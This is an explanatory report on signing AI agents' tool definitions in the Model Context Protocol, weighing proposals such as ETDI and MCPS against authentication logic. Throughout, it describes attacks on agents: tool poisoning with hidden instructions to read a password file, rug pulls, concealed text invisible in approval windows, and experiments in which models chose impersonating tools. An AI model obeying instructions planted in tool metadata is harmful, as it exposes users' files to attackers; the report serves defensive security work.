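# Signed tool metadata: what a signature proves about an AI agent's tools, and what it does not

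## What a tool says about itself, and what a signature is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling other software, known as tools, to do things like search a mailbox, query a database or delete a file. The model chooses among tools by reading a short description of each, written by the tool's author. A tool's metadata, or tool definition, consists of this description, the tool's name, its input format and a few optional safety labels such as "read-only". An author can sign the definition by attaching a signature, a value that lets anyone check whose key produced it and whether the definition has been changed since.

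A signature does not prove that the signed text is true. A tool can have a valid signature and the label "read-only" and still delete files. People who build these systems disagree about how to handle this. Some still want authors to sign tool definitions. Others would rather restrict what a tool can do, rely on publishers with a reputation to lose, or sign test results instead of the author's claims.

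### How an agent gets its tools

Most of the argument concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

In MCP, the host is the application that runs the model and interacts with the user, such as a chat program or code editor. A server is a program, on the user's machine or on the internet, that offers tools to the host. Model Context Protocol (2025) also describes clients, which are components inside the host that each talk to a server. One host can run several clients. The specification addresses many of its rules to clients, but where trust is concerned, client and host are in effect one party.

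The host first sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with its tool definitions. The host places these in the model's context, the text the model works from. When the model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, the host sends a `tools/call` request, the server runs the tool, and the result goes back into the context. Since the protocol's 28 July 2026 revision, each request stands alone, so a host can call a tool without opening a session first (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

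Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision, sets the rules for all this. It describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them on its own. It also says a human "SHOULD" always be able to refuse a call. In a specification, "SHOULD" marks advice that an implementer may have reasons to set aside.

Suppose that a small company, Larkfield (invented, like its product), sells a note-taking service and publishes a tool with which an agent can search a customer's notes. Larkfield's server would answer `tools/list` with something like this:

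```json
{
  "name": "search_notes",
  "description": "Search the user's notes and return matching passages.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "query": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["query"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

The `description` is for the model. The `inputSchema` sets the form of a call, here one piece of text to search for. The last line is the safety label, Larkfield's own statement that a search changes nothing. A definition may also include a display title, icons and an output format. The specification has no field for a signature or for the publisher's identity. Publishers can add other data under a general-purpose key, `_meta`, but a host will not act on entries it does not recognise.

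### Two ways to abuse a definition

A tool's definition can influence the model because the model reads it. Rashidi (2026) writes in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* that once a description is in the context, the model cannot tell it apart from a system prompt, the standing instructions that a host's developer gives the model. This makes two kinds of abuse possible.

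Tool poisoning means placing instructions in a tool definition to steer the model that reads it. If Larkfield's description also included an instruction to open the user's password file and add its contents to the query, the model might well follow it.

A rug pull is a change to a tool's definition or behaviour after the user has approved it. Larkfield could offer the harmless `search_notes` in March, collect approvals, and switch to the poisoned version in June.

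Rug pulls are possible because approval typically happens once and definitions can change at any time. The specification allows a server to change its list of tools, and recommends that a server which has announced support for change notices send one when it does. The notice tells the host to fetch the list again. Rashidi points out that its purpose is to refresh an out-of-date copy, and that nothing in the protocol obliges the host to show the user the new text. A careful host can still choose to do so. In the specification's sample reply, the list stays fresh for five minutes, so a host that follows such a setting may fetch a definition many times a day, even if the user has read it only once or not at all.

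### The four hints and their defaults

The protocol added safety labels, called annotations, in its revision of 26 March 2025. Apart from a display title, there are four, each true or false. Nuri (2025), who develops an MCP server, confirms in his updated guide, *MCP Tool Annotations*, that the July 2026 revision did not change the set of annotations or their defaults.

| Hint | Meaning of "true" | Value a host should assume if it is missing | Decision it informs |
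|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Whether to skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite, where "false" means it only adds | true | Whether to warn the user before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | false | Whether to retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open-ended range of outside parties, as a web search does | true | Whether to treat the output as possibly hostile text |

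The second and third hints have meaning only for a tool that is not read-only, so the host can ignore both for `search_notes`. Larkfield did not set `openWorldHint`, so the host should assume that it is true and be wary of what a search returns. That caution is reasonable because a user's notes may include text pasted from a stranger's email. The first three hints matter mostly before a call, as the official Model Context Protocol blog observed in March 2026, but `openWorldHint` matters just as much afterwards, when the output reaches the model.

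All four defaults assume the worst, so a tool without annotations counts as one that may modify or destroy things, is unsafe to call twice and is in contact with the outside world. Many servers ship without annotations, so a strict host will often apply these defaults.

The defaults also determine which false hints are dangerous. In a host that honours them, a missing hint never makes a tool look safer than it is. A dishonest author therefore gains nothing by marking a tool as destructive, because the host would assume that anyway. Only false hints that make the host less cautious are useful to such an author, and `readOnlyHint: true` is the most useful because it can let the tool run without the user's approval. Not all hosts follow the defaults. According to Nuri, VS Code, a widely used code editor, offers a review of an open-world tool's result only when the author has explicitly set `openWorldHint`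 to true, so an author can avoid that review by leaving the hint out.

Honest authors can get the hints wrong too, partly because the wording is open to interpretation. The schema behind the newest revision, which Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28* reproduces in the official Python kit, defines a read-only tool as one that does not modify its environment. The C# kit has a stricter definition in Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, where a read-only tool does not create, update or delete data in any system. Suppose Larkfield's server writes each query to a log. `search_notes` is then not read-only under the C# definition. Under the schema's definition, the answer depends on whether the log is part of the "environment", and I suspect most developers would not consider the log at all.

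`openWorldHint` is even less precise, because "external" may mean outside the machine or outside the company network, depending on where the server runs. Nuri sets the hint to true for a tool that lists software installed on a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines managed together), but describes this as a judgement call. Nuri also notes that OpenAI's guidance does not count a private workspace as open-world merely because somebody else hosts it.

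### The "trusted server" rule

To guard against false hints, the specification says that "clients MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers." The word "MUST" makes this rule binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard, and the July 2026 revision keeps it. A comment in the schema adds that clients should never decide whether to use a tool based on annotations from an untrusted server. The idea dates from the first version with annotations, in March 2025. That text, in a copy at Glama (2025), warns that tools amount to arbitrary code execution, meaning they can do whatever their programmer wrote, and says that hosts should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

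The rule came out of a disagreement during the original review. Basil Hosmer of Anthropic wrote the proposal (Dumbris, 2026, *MCP Tool Annotations*). Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's two creators, granted that the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title, and especially those that describe what a tool does.

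The published text took a middle course, as the Model Context Protocol blog recounts. It calls every annotation a hint, requires clients to distrust hints by default, and lets each client decide how much weight to give a hint based on what it knows about the server. The blog's position on the title now differs from Hosmer's, since an untrusted title can at worst give the user a bad display name. Its position on `readOnlyHint` matches his, because skipping a confirmation makes sense only if one believes the hint.

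I don't think the compromise answers Spahr-Summers's question. It moves the question from the hint to the server, and the specification's page on tools gives no test for when a server is trusted. In practice, most hosts trust any server the user has chosen to install and draw no finer distinction. That choice is weak evidence that a server deserves trust, particularly when the user knows little about its publisher. The working group for annotations still lists how they should interact with trust and security among the open questions on its Model Context Protocol page.

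### Hashes, keys, signatures, certificates and pins

Signing offers the host some evidence about the server's side. It relies on a handful of ideas that are much older than AI agents.

A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a program computes from the exact bytes of a piece of data, such as Larkfield's definition. The same bytes always produce the same hash, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash, so comparing two hashes is as good as comparing the texts.

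A key pair consists of two matching numbers, a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. To sign a definition, Larkfield feeds its private key and the definition's bytes into a program, which returns a digital signature. To verify the signature, a host feeds in the public key, the bytes it received and the signature, and gets back "yes" or "no". "Yes" means that somebody with the private key signed exactly these bytes. The answer is "no" if an intermediary has added a sentence to the description. It is also "no" if a program along the way has put the fields in a different order, although the meaning is the same, so any signing scheme has to fix how a definition is written out before anyone signs it.

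Verification shows only which key made a signature. If a thief copies Larkfield's private key, the thief's signatures verify as well as the company's own until hosts receive notice to stop trusting that key. Withdrawing trust in a key is called revocation.

The host also needs a way to verify that a public key is Larkfield's. A certificate is a signed statement in which a third party, called a certificate authority, vouches that a given public key belongs to a given name. Web browsers rely on certificates when they connect to a bank. The host has to trust the authority, and the certificate establishes only what the authority checked, which may be no more than control of a web address. A certificate for Larkfield does not show that Larkfield is honest or competent.

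Pinning does not need the third party. When the user approves a tool, a host that pins stores something and afterwards refuses whatever does not match it. If it pins the hash of the definition, every later edit, even a corrected spelling mistake, stops the tool until the user approves it again. If it pins Larkfield's public key, the company can revise its definition without a new approval, but the host will also accept a poisoned revision if the company or a thief signs it with the matching private key. Hash pinning is the stricter defence against rug pulls of the definition, but it does nothing against a rug pull of the behaviour, because Larkfield can change the code on its server without changing the definition.

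Before a host lets the model call `search_notes` without asking the user, it could check who wrote the tool's one reassuring line and whether that line is true. The protocol provides only weak evidence of who wrote it. Servers are supposed to attach a name and version to each result, but the Python kit's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *mcp types*, describes that value as "self-reported and unverified" and rules it out for any security purpose. A signature backed by a certificate or a pinned key would be much better evidence. Whether the line is true depends on whether a search really leaves the user's notes, and everything else the tool can reach, unchanged.

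## The case for signing tool definitions

The argument for signing tool definitions starts with the rug pull, an attack that works because users approve a tool once and its definition can change afterwards. A host that has stored neither a key nor a hash cannot check whether the current definition is the one the user approved, or whether the publisher wrote it.

In *ETDI*, Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) make this argument and propose the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, an extension to MCP under which publishers sign their definitions and hosts verify them. They note that hosts typically do not recheck an approved tool's definition before each call, and that users are unlikely to scrutinise a tool they believe they have already vetted. Rashidi tested part of this with a working client and server. After approval, a harmless definition was replaced with a hostile one, and nothing in the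 protocol forced a second approval. Servers built on three independent Python libraries gave the same result.

The same gap makes impersonation easy. Bhatt and colleagues imagine a document scanner from a respected company, "TrustedSoft Inc.", and an attacker who publishes a second scanner with the same name, description and input format, and who also gives TrustedSoft as the provider. The host receives two identical entries and has nothing it can check. (Bhatt and colleagues call this attack "tool poisoning", the term Rashidi uses for planting instructions in a definition.)

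Browser extensions and package registries such as npm and PyPI, where programmers download other people's code, started out open and moved to stronger signing and publisher checks after attackers abused them. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) draw a parallel with MCP in *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security, and recommend signed packages or tool definitions "where feasible".

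The argument for signing tool definitions is that a host that gives any weight to the words "read-only" should know who wrote them. The argument doesn't depend on signed tools being honest. A host that ignored definitions wouldn't need to know who wrote them, but few hosts can ignore them, because the model reads them to choose its tools.

### Signing `search_notes` step by step

Suppose Larkfield signs its definition under a scheme like ETDI's. It first adds a version number, 1.0.0, so that hosts can tell releases apart.

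Then it has to settle on exact bytes. JSON, the text format in which MCP servers send definitions, allows many ways of writing the same content. Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, gives the example of a field `a` with the value 1.0, which JavaScript's standard function writes as `{"a":1}` and Python's as `{"a": 1.0}`. A signature made in one language would therefore fail in the other. RFC 8785, a specification published in 2020, prescribes a single canonical encoding. It sorts the fields by name at every level, drops the spaces and line breaks between them, and fixes one way of writing each number and special character. Under these rules Larkfield's definition becomes one unbroken line:

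```json
{"annotations":{"readOnlyHint":true},"description":"Search the user's notes and return matching passages.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"query":{"type":"string"}},"required":["query"],"type":"object"},"name":"search_notes","version":"1.0.0"}
```

Larkfield can still publish the definition in any layout it likes, because the host will work out the canonical form for itself.

The remaining steps on Larkfield's side are short. It runs the line through SHA-256, a standard hash function with a 256-bit output, and signs the result. If *D* is the definition and *C* the canonical encoding:

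```
h = SHA-256(C(D))
s = Sign(private key, h)
```

Larkfield's server now sends *D* together with the signature *s* and a pointer to the company's public key.

The host has to find that key, and the whole scheme depends on where it looks. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that hosts could ship with the keys of known publishers, consult a trusted key registry, or rely on certificates. The one thing a host must not do is accept a key merely because it arrived with the definition, since an attacker could replace both at once. With the key in hand, the host takes the definition it received, *D′*, and computes:

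```
Verify(public key, SHA-256(C(D′)), s)
```

If the answer is yes, the host shows the definition to the user. Once the user approves it, the host pins it by storing its version and hash.

Suppose that a gateway, a program that relays traffic between a host and several servers, changes one word of the description, so that it reads "return all passages" instead of "return matching passages". An agent might then use the tool to copy the whole notebook. The host encodes and hashes the altered text, and about half of the hash's 256 bits differ, as they would after any edit. Verification returns "no". The gateway cannot produce a valid signature for the altered text without Larkfield's private key, and an ETDI host rejects the tool without asking the user. If the gateway had only indented the JSON or moved `name` to the top, the canonical line would have been the same and verification would have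 returned "yes".

The gateway can also delete the signature, so signing protects a user only if the host acts on unsigned tools. ETDI leaves this to the host's policy, which may be to hide such tools, warn about them or block them. Until most publishers sign, blocking would cut users off from most of their tools, and warnings would appear on nearly every tool, so people would learn to ignore them.

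In June, Larkfield adds an optional input that limits a search to one folder, and releases version 1.1.0 with a new signature. The signature verifies, but the hash differs from the pinned one and the version is higher, so the host shows the new definition and asks again. In ETDI's sample code, the host also asks again if the definition changes but the version number does not. Since the signature has already passed, only someone with Larkfield's key can have made that change, so the rule catches a publisher who tries to avoid a prompt by editing the text without changing the version number. If the host receives an older version, it may allow it, warn or block it. Caution makes sense because an attacker could resend an old definition that Larkfield had signed but later withdrawn for good reason.

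### What a signature adds to a pin

Hash pinning already stops rug pulls of the definition, and it requires no keys, certificates or cooperation from publishers. A sceptic can therefore fairly ask why Larkfield has to be involved.

Pinning alone does not protect the first connection, because the host has nothing to compare the definition with and accepts whatever arrives. This practice is known as trust on first use. If the gateway has already added its poisoned sentence, the host pins it with the rest of the definition. If the definition is signed and the host has the signer's key from an independent source, the host can detect the alteration before the user approves anything.

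With a pin alone, a user who sees the hash change also has to guess whether the new text is an update from Larkfield or a forgery. If the definition is signed, the host discards forgeries and asks the user only about changes the key holder made. A signed definition is also evidence that the user could show to others. If `search_notes` turns out to delete notes, Larkfield cannot easily deny having labelled it read-only.

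Signing does not cut the number of prompts for genuine updates, which is a real drawback. A publisher that revised a description every week would trigger 52 prompts a year for each user, most of them for unimportant changes. Bhatt and colleagues list the design of these re-approvals among ETDI's open challenges. Pinning the key instead would avoid these prompts but let a hostile publisher's updates through, and I doubt that any signing scheme can avoid this trade-off. A host could perhaps reduce the prompts by asking again only when a change affects the safety hints, inputs or permissions, but a poisoned description would then pass without a prompt.

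### What each proposal signs

The proposals differ in how much of the definition they cover, and the safety hints fare badly.

ETDI signs a tool's name, description, input and output formats, version and required permissions. Bhatt and colleagues do not list annotations among the signed fields, but the permissions partly make up for this. They can be expressed as scopes in OAuth, a widely used standard by which a service issues tokens that limit what their holders may do. A scope for reading notes means much the same as `readOnlyHint: true`, and a service can enforce it.

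Publishers may also include a hash of the tool's API contract, a machine-readable description of the web service behind it. If the contract changes, the hash changes, and the host asks for a new approval. But this check can miss a change in what the tool does. In one of the paper's scenarios, a wallpaper tool later starts to search the user's documents for financial data, still under version 1.0. The publisher could make that change without altering the contract, which describes what goes into the service and what comes out, and the old signature would still verify.

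Sharif's MCPS ("MCP Secure") is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Internet-Drafts expire within six months and are not standards. In MCPS, a "passport" ties a publisher's key to its web address. Trust Authorities, which act as certificate authorities, issue the passports. Any organisation can run one, and each host decides which ones to trust. The draft defines five trust levels, from 0 to 4. Tool signatures are compulsory only from level 3, where the authority must also have verified that the publisher controls its address. If a pinned definition changes, the default is to ask the user at levels 1 and 2 and to reject the tool at levels 3 and 4.

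Sharif describes the tool signature as covering the "full tool object", but the signing procedure includes only four fields: the author's web address, the description, the input format and the name. It omits the annotations. Larkfield could therefore publish `search_notes` without a hint, wait for approval, and then add `readOnlyHint: true`. The signature would still verify, the pinned hash would still match, and no user would get a prompt. The draft also requires each party to sign every message it sends. This would expose a gateway that added the hint in transit, but not a publisher that added it itself.

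The pin in MCPS also has a gap, because the verification steps require the host to compare the hash the server sends with the one it stored, but not to compute the hash itself. If a host follows the steps literally, a dishonest publisher can sign a new description, send the old hash with it, and pass the check. A careful programmer would compute the hash anyway, and both gaps would be easy to close in a later draft. The protocol's July 2026 revision may require a larger repair, because MCPS sets up its security in the handshake that opens a session, and a host can now call a tool without that handshake.

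In *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026) sign a record of a single tool request rather than a tool definition. This "manifest" contains the tool's identifier, the inputs, the permitted scope, the policy that applies and the time.

| Proposal | What carries the signature | Are the safety hints signed? | Who signs |
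|---|---|---|---|
| ETDI | The published definition, with version and permissions | Not among the fields it names | The publisher |
| MCPS | Name, description, input format and author's address | No | The publisher, with a key that a Trust Authority vouches for |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | Each tool request | No, because it signs no published definition | The operator's own signing service |

The third column matters most for a report on safety hints, because a scheme that leaves `readOnlyHint` unsigned can show who described the tool but not who labeled it read-only.

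### Speed and reliability

ETDI has a prototype but no measurements, so the measurements by Jamshidi and colleagues are useful even though their system signs requests rather than tool definitions. For each request, the system puts the manifest in canonical form, checks it against policy rules and a time limit, signs it, verifies the signature before the tool runs, and adds the request to a transparency log. They tested it on batches of 100 to 50,000 synthetic manifests, generated with three language models, and planted faults such as expired timestamps, forged signatures, replayed requests and unauthorised permissions.

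In four simulated settings, including healthcare and finance, the system rejected 98.7% to 99.4% of the bad requests. Verification took 3.8 to 4.8 milliseconds on average. The paper's abstract gives an upper limit of 9.4 milliseconds on edge devices (small computers close to the user), but the detailed results do not include that figure. Either delay is tiny compared with the seconds a model may take to answer. A host that verified tool definitions would also do so less often, once per fetched list instead of once per call.

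The researchers then switched off one component at a time. The complete system accepted 0.8% of the bad requests, compared with 18.7% without signatures. Without canonical encoding it accepted 6.7%, which supports Sharif's emphasis on exact bytes.

I would not rely on the rejection rates beyond that. The system had rules against the kinds of faults that were planted, so the test is better evidence of whether the software worked than of how it would fare against an inventive attacker. The threat model leaves out insiders, compromised model runtimes and dishonest verification servers. The paper's table of settings still has placeholders for the signature scheme, the hardware and the number of runs, so nobody could repeat the experiment from it. Only about 80% of verifications succeeded, whatever the batch size, and Jamshidi and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to delays in passing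 on news of revoked keys. Users would soon want to turn off a product that failed this often.

A signed request can show that nobody altered the agent's call on its way to `search_notes`, but not that the description that led the agent to make the call came from Larkfield.

### Five attacks

The table assumes a scheme that signs the whole definition, including hints. The registry in the second row is an online catalogue where users or hosts get tools.

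| Attack | Does the signature check stop it? | What a pinned hash adds |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway alters the definition in transit | Yes, if the host refuses unsigned definitions | Stops the tool for users who approved the original |
| A hijacked registry serves an altered definition | Yes, if the host's copy of the key comes from elsewhere | Stops the tool for users who approved the original |
| Another server copies the tool's name | Only if the copy claims to be Larkfield's. A copy with its own valid signature passes | Nothing, because the host treats the copy as a new tool |
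| The publisher changes the definition after approval | No, because the publisher signs the new text too | Stops the tool until the user approves again |
| The definition was false from the start | No | Nothing. The pin preserves the false text |

Signatures are most useful in the first two rows, where someone other than the publisher alters the definition. TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses, already prevents some of this. A host normally uses it to reach a remote server, and it stops strangers on the network from changing anything. But TLS protects one connection at a time and ends at the gateway or the registry, while the author's signature can still be checked when the definition reaches the host.

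The registry row applies fully only if the registry doesn't also distribute the publishers' keys. If it does, whoever hijacks it can replace both Larkfield's key and Larkfield's definitions, and every check on a new user's machine will pass. Existing users are safer if their hosts have pinned the key.

The last two rows concern the publisher's own conduct. In the fourth, the pin provides all the protection, but it covers only the tool's definition, not the code behind it. In the fifth, signing only identifies the publisher responsible. Sharif accepts this limit and warns implementers not to treat a valid signature as evidence that a tool is safe.

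Two further problems arise between the signature and the person or model that relies on it, whether or not the author is honest about what the tool does.

### What the user saw and what the author signed

A signature covers the bytes of a tool definition, which can differ from what the user sees on screen and approves. Rashidi found that MCP does not require the approval window to match what the model receives, and that a definition can contain text that reaches the model but does not appear in the window.

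If Larkfield, or someone with its key, signed such a definition, every step of the scheme would succeed. The host would find the signature valid, show the user a harmless sentence, and pin the hash of the whole text, including the hidden part. The pin would then protect the poisoned version against change. Canonical encoding would not help, because it specifies how the content is written but not which parts a person can see. Rashidi notes that ETDI also does not prevent a properly registered tool from carrying concealed instructions.

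The host has to provide the remedy. Rashidi proposes an approval window that faithfully shows the underlying bytes. In a signing scheme, the host could build this window from the same canonical text that it hashes, and refuse or visibly mark anything it cannot display. This seems a modest requirement, and without it the user may approve a different text from the one the publisher signed.

### A valid key from the wrong provider

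A host can also verify everything correctly and still call a tool from a provider the user did not intend. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, 2026) calls this tool-provider misbinding and measures how often it happens.

They connected an agent to two servers. The legitimate one offered a tool that fetches a dataset and stores it. The other belonged to an attacker who could only advertise a tool of its own. They varied the attacker's tool by name (copied or unrelated), description (copied, unrelated, or rewritten to sound official) and input format (compatible with the task or not), which gave twelve combinations. For each combination, they gave five models ten wordings of the same request, five times per wording, for a total of 50 trials per model. Half of the wordings stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider. For four of the combinations,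 the table gives the share of trials in which the model chose the attacker's tool.

| Attacker's tool | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied name only | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Copied name and description, incompatible inputs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Copied name and description, compatible inputs | 100% | 6% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
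| Unrelated name, official-sounding description, compatible inputs | 4% | 0% | 42% | 20% | 50% |

Copying only a tool's name had almost no effect. When the attacker's tool also copied the description and accepted compatible inputs, three models chose it every time. Claude Sonnet 5 asked the user which tool to use in 94% of trials, while Gemini 2.5 Pro asked in 16% and chose the attacker's tool in the rest. When the attacker advertised ten such tools instead of one, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 chose an attacker's tool rose from 6% to 16%.

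The exact percentages may not generalize. Anbiaee and colleagues tested a single task, and one might have expected the models to split between two nearly identical tools. Three models instead picked the attacker's tool in all 150 trials, which suggests that something besides the text, perhaps the order of the tools in the list, influenced the choice. Still, the finding that the models could not reliably tell whose tool they were calling seems solid.

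None of the tools in the experiment had signatures, so the effect of signing has to be inferred. Verification alone would have changed nothing, because the attacker can sign its own tool with its own key and get a genuine certificate for its own web address. The host would then correctly confirm that the tool comes from the attacker. Signing helps only if the host also knows which provider the user wants. Anbiaee and colleagues list signed manifests, tool identifiers tied to a provider, and enforcement by the client as possible remedies.

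Enforcement matters most, and the last row of the table suggests why. In that test, the attacker had no trusted name to exploit, only a description with unsupported claims of approval or official verification, yet it received half of DeepSeek V3's calls. If a host merely added "verified publisher: Larkfield" to the text that the model reads, an attacker could write something similar in its own description. The host would have to compare the keys itself, outside the model's context, and refuse the call when the key behind the chosen tool is not the one that the user approved for the job.

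## The case that a signature says nothing about behaviour

Suppose Larkfield has signed the whole definition of `search_notes`, including the hint, and the host has made every check correctly. The host now knows that Larkfield wrote `"readOnlyHint": true`. Critics of signing argue that the host has still learned nothing about whether a search leaves the notes unchanged, which is what it needed to know.

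Computer scientists formalised the objection around 1990, while checking the protocols computers use to identify themselves to one another.

### Three rules for believing a message

Burrows, Abadi and Needham, in *A Logic of Authentication* (1990), set out a small formal language for what each party to a protocol is entitled to believe after each message. A party, which they call a principal, may be a person, a computer or a service. Below, P receives a message, Q sends it, X is a statement, K is a public key and K⁻¹ is the private key that matches it. The language has a few expressions with fixed meanings:

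| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P believes X | P is entitled to act as though X is true |
| P sees X | P has received a message containing X and can read it |
| Q said X | Q at some time sent a message containing X, and believed X when sending it |
| fresh(X) | Nobody sent X in any message before the current exchange began |
| Q controls X | Q is an authority on X, and others should trust Q on it |

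The message-meaning rule tells the receiver who sent something. The premises stand above the line and the conclusion below it.

```
P believes (K is Q's public key),   P sees X signed with K⁻¹
------------------------------------------------------------
P believes (Q said X)
```

If the host believes that a key belongs to Larkfield and receives a statement signed with the matching private key, it may believe that Larkfield once made that statement.

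The nonce-verification rule checks that the statement is current. A nonce is a value created for a single exchange, such as a random number, and its presence shows that a message is not an old one sent again.

```
P believes fresh(X),   P believes (Q said X)
--------------------------------------------
P believes (Q believes X)
```

If the host believes that the statement is new and that Larkfield said it, the host may believe that Larkfield holds it to be true now.

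The jurisdiction rule takes the receiver from the speaker's belief to its own.

```
P believes (Q controls X),   P believes (Q believes X)
------------------------------------------------------
P believes X
```

If the host regards Larkfield as an authority on the statement and believes that Larkfield holds it to be true, the host may believe it too. Jurisdiction is the only one of the three rules that ends in a belief about the statement itself rather than about Larkfield.

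### How far `search_notes` gets

Let R be the statement "`search_notes` is read-only", which Larkfield's signed definition contains in the form of the hint. The host has both premises of the message-meaning rule, one from the certificate or the pinned key and the other from the signed bytes. It may therefore believe that Larkfield said everything in the definition, including R. Under a scheme like MCPS, whose signature leaves out the annotations, the host cannot even conclude that Larkfield said R.

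Nonce verification requires the message to contain something the host knows is new. Nothing in Larkfield's definition qualifies, not even the version number, since "1.0.0" is the same text whenever anyone sends it. The host could send a random number and have Larkfield's server sign it together with the definition, because the logic counts a whole message as fresh if any part of it is. But Larkfield would then have to keep its private key on a machine that answers requests all day, where a thief is more likely to reach it. A signed date is easier, but the company has to keep renewing it.

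Burrows and colleagues found this gap in a draft of X.509, the standard on which web certificates rest. The draft suggested that in one of its protocols the recipient need not check the timestamp on the opening message. Without that check, the recipient can conclude only that the sender sent it at some point, and an intruder can resend an old message and go on to impersonate the sender. A host that accepts an undated definition has a similar problem, because a definition that Larkfield has withdrawn still verifies.

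Even with a fresh signature, the host can conclude "Larkfield believes R" only if Larkfield is honest. The logic assumes honesty by defining "said" so that a principal who said X believed X at the time, and Burrows and colleagues state that they make no attempt to deal with an untrustworthy principal. This suited their purpose of finding out whether an outsider could fool two well-meaning parties, but a publisher who lies about a tool is one of the two parties. Abadi and Tuttle (1991), in *A Semantics for a Logic of Authentication*, identified the implicit assumption of honesty, objected that it is not well defined in general, and reformulated the logic to do without it.

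The host also has no premise of the form "Larkfield controls R". In the protocols that Burrows and colleagues analysed, jurisdiction is a starting assumption. In Kerberos, a login system that began at MIT, both parties assume that a central server has jurisdiction over which keys are good for their conversation, which is sensible because the server makes the keys. In a public-key protocol by Needham and Schroeder, the parties assume that a certification authority has jurisdiction over which public key belongs to whom. Similarly, if the host trusts the authority that issued Larkfield's certificate on names and keys, it may conclude that the key is Larkfield's, but the authority has no jurisdiction over what a search does to the notes.

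The notation allows one principal to have jurisdiction over another's jurisdiction. A host might assume that a reviewer is an authority on which publishers to believe, and then derive "Larkfield controls R" from the reviewer's statement. The host still has to start from an assumption about somebody, which no key can supply.

### Commands and facts

A few years later, Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (1993), built a related logic for deciding which requests a computer system should obey. They wrote "A says s" for a statement s by a principal A, and defined jurisdiction directly in terms of it, where ⊃ means "implies":

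```
A controls s   =   (A says s) ⊃ s
```

The calculus treats a key as a principal too. A signature gives "Larkfield's key says R", and the certificate ties the key to the company, so the host has "Larkfield says R". The host lacks the step from there to R, which is "Larkfield controls R". This version has no separate step for belief, so trusting Larkfield on R means trusting it to be both honest and correct, and a publisher can fail at either.

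Abadi and colleagues reduce authentication and access control to two basic questions, "who is speaking?" and "who is trusted?" Their example is a user who asks a system to delete his files. In their calculus, an access control list is a list of "controls" entries for such requests. Once the system knows the request comes from the user and finds him on the list, it has nothing left to check, because he is entitled to have his files deleted.

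The same notation covers factual statements, but a "controls" entry is harder to justify for them. Being entitled to state that `search_notes` is read-only doesn't make it read-only. People are used to settling whether a command is legitimate with a key, as in logins and payments, and can easily expect a key to settle a fact as well, which probably explains part of the appeal of signatures for tool metadata. MCP's rule that clients must distrust annotations "unless they come from trusted servers" is the jurisdiction premise in ordinary prose.

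The logical argument shows only that "read-only" doesn't follow from a signature. It leaves open whether a signature is evidence that the label is accurate. If publishers who sign turned out to mislabel their tools less often than others, a host could reasonably be somewhat less wary of signed tools. Only evidence about actual publishers can settle whether they do.

### From the claim to the conduct

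Even an honest Larkfield could sign a hint that turns out to be false. Whether the hint correctly describes what happens to the notes depends on three links: between the definition and the code behind it, between that code and what it does when it runs, and between what it does and what the company claimed. Any of these can fail while the signature still verifies.

If the publisher signs only the metadata, nothing links the definition to the code. The text that Larkfield signed doesn't identify a program, so the company can change its code without changing the definition.

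How far a host could repair this depends on where the server runs. Rashidi describes a local server as a program that the host itself starts, so the host has the files and could check a hash of them. This check would help but would not catch everything. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that a server can load code while it runs, which can change its behaviour without an update to the main package. In one of its scenarios, a server fetches its core files from an outside host, and an attacker replaces them there after the user has approved the tool.

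With a remote server, the host has no files to check, only replies to its requests. Larkfield could publish its source code, and even sign it, but the host couldn't verify that this code had produced the replies. The company might run one program for auditors and another for customers. Remote attestation, in which hardware certifies what software a machine has loaded, is an attempt to solve this problem, but an ordinary MCP connection provides nothing like it.

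Even if a publisher signs the whole program and the host can check it, the signature does not establish how the program will behave, because the same code can do different things on different runs, depending on its inputs, the date or what it has stored from before. The code can also contain things the publisher never noticed, such as a fault in a library that somebody else wrote. Burrows and colleagues observed of X.509 that a signature over an encrypted passage does not show that the signer knew what was in it, since the signer might have copied the passage from someone else's message. Similarly, a company that signs a release containing forty outside libraries often does not know everything that is in it.

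Whether a tool's behaviour contradicts a claim about it depends on what the claim's words cover. If `search_notes` changed nothing but sent a copy of every matching passage to an advertiser, its read-only hint would arguably be true under the schema's definition, though not under the C# kit's stricter one if the advertiser stored the copy. A user who sees "read-only" is likely to think the tool is harmless, and would be wrong even though Larkfield had not literally lied.

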